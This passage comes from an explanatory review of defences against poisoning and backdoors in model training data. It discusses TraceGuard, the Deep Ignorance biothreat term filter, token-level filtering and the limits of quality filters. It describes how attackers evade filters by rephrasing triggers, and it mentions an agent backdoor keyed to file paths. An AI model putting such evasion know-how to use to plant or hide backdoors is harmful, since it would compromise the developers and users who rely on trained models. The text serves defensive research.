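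Furukawa and Oprea had not tuned the attack to these detectors, so the detectors failed even without deliberate evasion. Each example was relevant, well written and harmless on its own, and the judge assessed exactly those properties. Searching for the attacker's repeated prompt template would have worked much better, but only for someone who already knew the attack, and the attacker could vary the wording.

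### Looking for patterns across documents

If a poisoned example can look harmless alone, a defender might do better by comparing examples with one another. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a small set of poisoned examples can work only if they all push the model in the same direction. That shared purpose should leave traces across the corpus, such as a repeated phrase, even when every example looks natural.

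They tested the idea on images paired with captions or other text. For each example $i$, TraceGuard finds the ten examples with the most similar images and measures how well their texts match its own:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \cos(y_i, y_j).$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of ten neighbours and $y$ is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. If an attacker captions photographs of dogs as cats, the captions will differ in meaning from those of similar photographs and $S$ will be low. Other measurements include how often a phrase in the text recurs across the corpus, and how much $S$ rises when that phrase is deleted. TraceGuard ranks the examples in several ways, looks for those near the top of more than one ranking, and infers from the data how many to remove.

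Across 19 attack configurations, the defence removed an average of 98.4% of the poison, along with 5.4% of the clean examples. The competing defence that caught the most poison, a filter that uses a vision-language model to look for inconsistencies, removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. After training on the filtered data, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 configurations.

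Li and colleagues also tested TraceGuard against an attacker who knew how it worked, which few papers on filtering do. The attacker used two alternative phrasings for one backdoor, which reduced the share of poison that TraceGuard caught to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. With another backdoor, BadCLIP++, the attacker reduced the share caught to 1%, but the changes also lowered the attack's success rate before filtering from 87.4% to 8.1%. Evading the filter sometimes makes the attack largely ineffective, as the theory predicts, and sometimes weakens it much less.

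Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. In one configuration, TraceGuard removed 91% of it, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% with no defence. Removing all of the poison reduced the success rate to 1.6%.

The method also removes data from collections that contain no poison. It discarded 5% to 10% of the data in single-source collections and 20% in one that mixed sources.

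The most serious limit for pretraining is that TraceGuard may miss rare poison. It missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four rates tested between zero and 5%, whereas the gibberish backdoor needed 0.00016% of one model's training tokens. Only some of TraceGuard's measurements would carry over to text corpora, which have no images to compare with the words. One that would is how often a phrase recurs, but 250 appearances of a trigger would hardly stand out among billions of pages.

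### Filters that remove a named kind of content

Data filtering has worked best where developers can say exactly what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For safety, they worked with a harmless substitute for this knowledge, using 24,453 papers that the makers of an existing benchmark had collected on topics such as modifying viruses.

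A language model extracted specialised terms from most of these papers, and the team kept 6,178 of them. The strict version of their filter discards any document that contains at least two of these terms. A milder version passes those documents to a second classifier, which decides whether to discard them. Even running both stages on all of the data added less than 1% to the computation that training required.

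How good such a filter is depends on its recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{target documents removed}}{\text{all target documents}}.$$

Measuring a filter's catch rate requires a known set of targets. Experts had labelled examples of the target, so the team could set some aside and test the term list on them, and it caught 98%. Between 44% and 58% of the test documents it flagged were real targets, so about half were harmless. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, all from a corpus that had already passed DCLM's quality filter.

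Filtering lowered accuracy from 43% to 35% on biothreat questions that a model cannot answer by guessing from the options, where chance is 25%. The average score on general benchmarks fell by less than one point. The filtered models also resisted an attacker who tried to restore the biothreat knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training.

The 98% figure covers only scientific papers and versions of them that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The term list had already flagged every ordinary web page in the test, so the test could not reveal web pages that the list would miss. Even with a well-defined target, recall is known only for documents that resemble the labelled examples.

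Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens. A classifier marks medical tokens, and the model either does not learn from them or does not see them at all. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than dropping whole documents did. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained without the marked tokens predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were dropped instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

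A tool like this could cut a planted comment out of a good article if the classifier could recognise such comments. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

Their filter also depended heavily on accurate labels. When they flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small rise in its error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, but this somewhat weakened everything else the model learned. They also warn that some influential tokens may pass the filter because their influence is hard to trace.

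Poison in general can be anything from a changelog to a car review or a list of numbers, and nobody can label a representative sample of it because some attacks have not been thought of yet. A developer can therefore measure recall only on poison it already has. TraceGuard's 98.4% is an average over 19 known attacks, and a change of wording lowered the figure for one of them to 12.7%.

The authors of virology papers were not trying to hide from O'Brien's term list either, whereas a poisoner would avoid the listed words.

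Developers can recover part of the advantage by choosing the targets they most want to protect and searching for poisons aimed at them. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested used file paths containing "anthropic". A company could search its corpus for technical documents that pair its own name with commands, and test the search by planting examples and measuring how many it finds. Each search would cover only one target.

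### Whether quality filters should be expected to stop poison

One view is that quality filters should not count as defences, because developers choose them to raise benchmark scores, not to stop poison. Li and colleagues make the same distinction for image data, treating quality and malicious influence on training as different targets. On this view, a developer who counts the quality filter as a security measure is worse off than one who doesn't, because the filter may raise the share of well-written poison while giving the impression that someone has checked for it.

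The first argument for relying on quality filters is that a fastText classifier can score billions of pages with far less compute than any method that examines meaning. The filters also have a fair chance of removing garbled text, including the gibberish that changed models most reliably in pretraining experiments. That would push attackers towards fluent prose, which does not always work as a poison.

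O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their filtered model more ignorant by teaching it false biology from papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten so that non-experts would not notice the errors. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the model's scores on real biology questions. They suspect that the errors did not form a coherent false belief because they were introduced one document at a time.

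If they are right, thousands of unrelated mistakes like those Poison Fountain produces may do little harm, but an attacker who repeats one consistent message could do more. The agent backdoor written as ordinary technical prose survived post-training, although at a large dose.

Filters therefore force attackers into a weaker kind of poison for some goals but not for others, and a developer cannot know in advance which goal an attacker has. A quality filter is worth having because it is cheap and hinders crude poison. But passing the filter gives no grounds for assuming that text is safe, and other defences have not yet been shown to stop the poison it misses at the scale of pretraining.

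Developers can at least measure the gap in their own pipelines by writing sample poisons of the kinds they fear, running them through every step, and comparing their survival rate with that of ordinary pages. The result would be a low estimate of the risk, because a real attacker can keep revising after the test.
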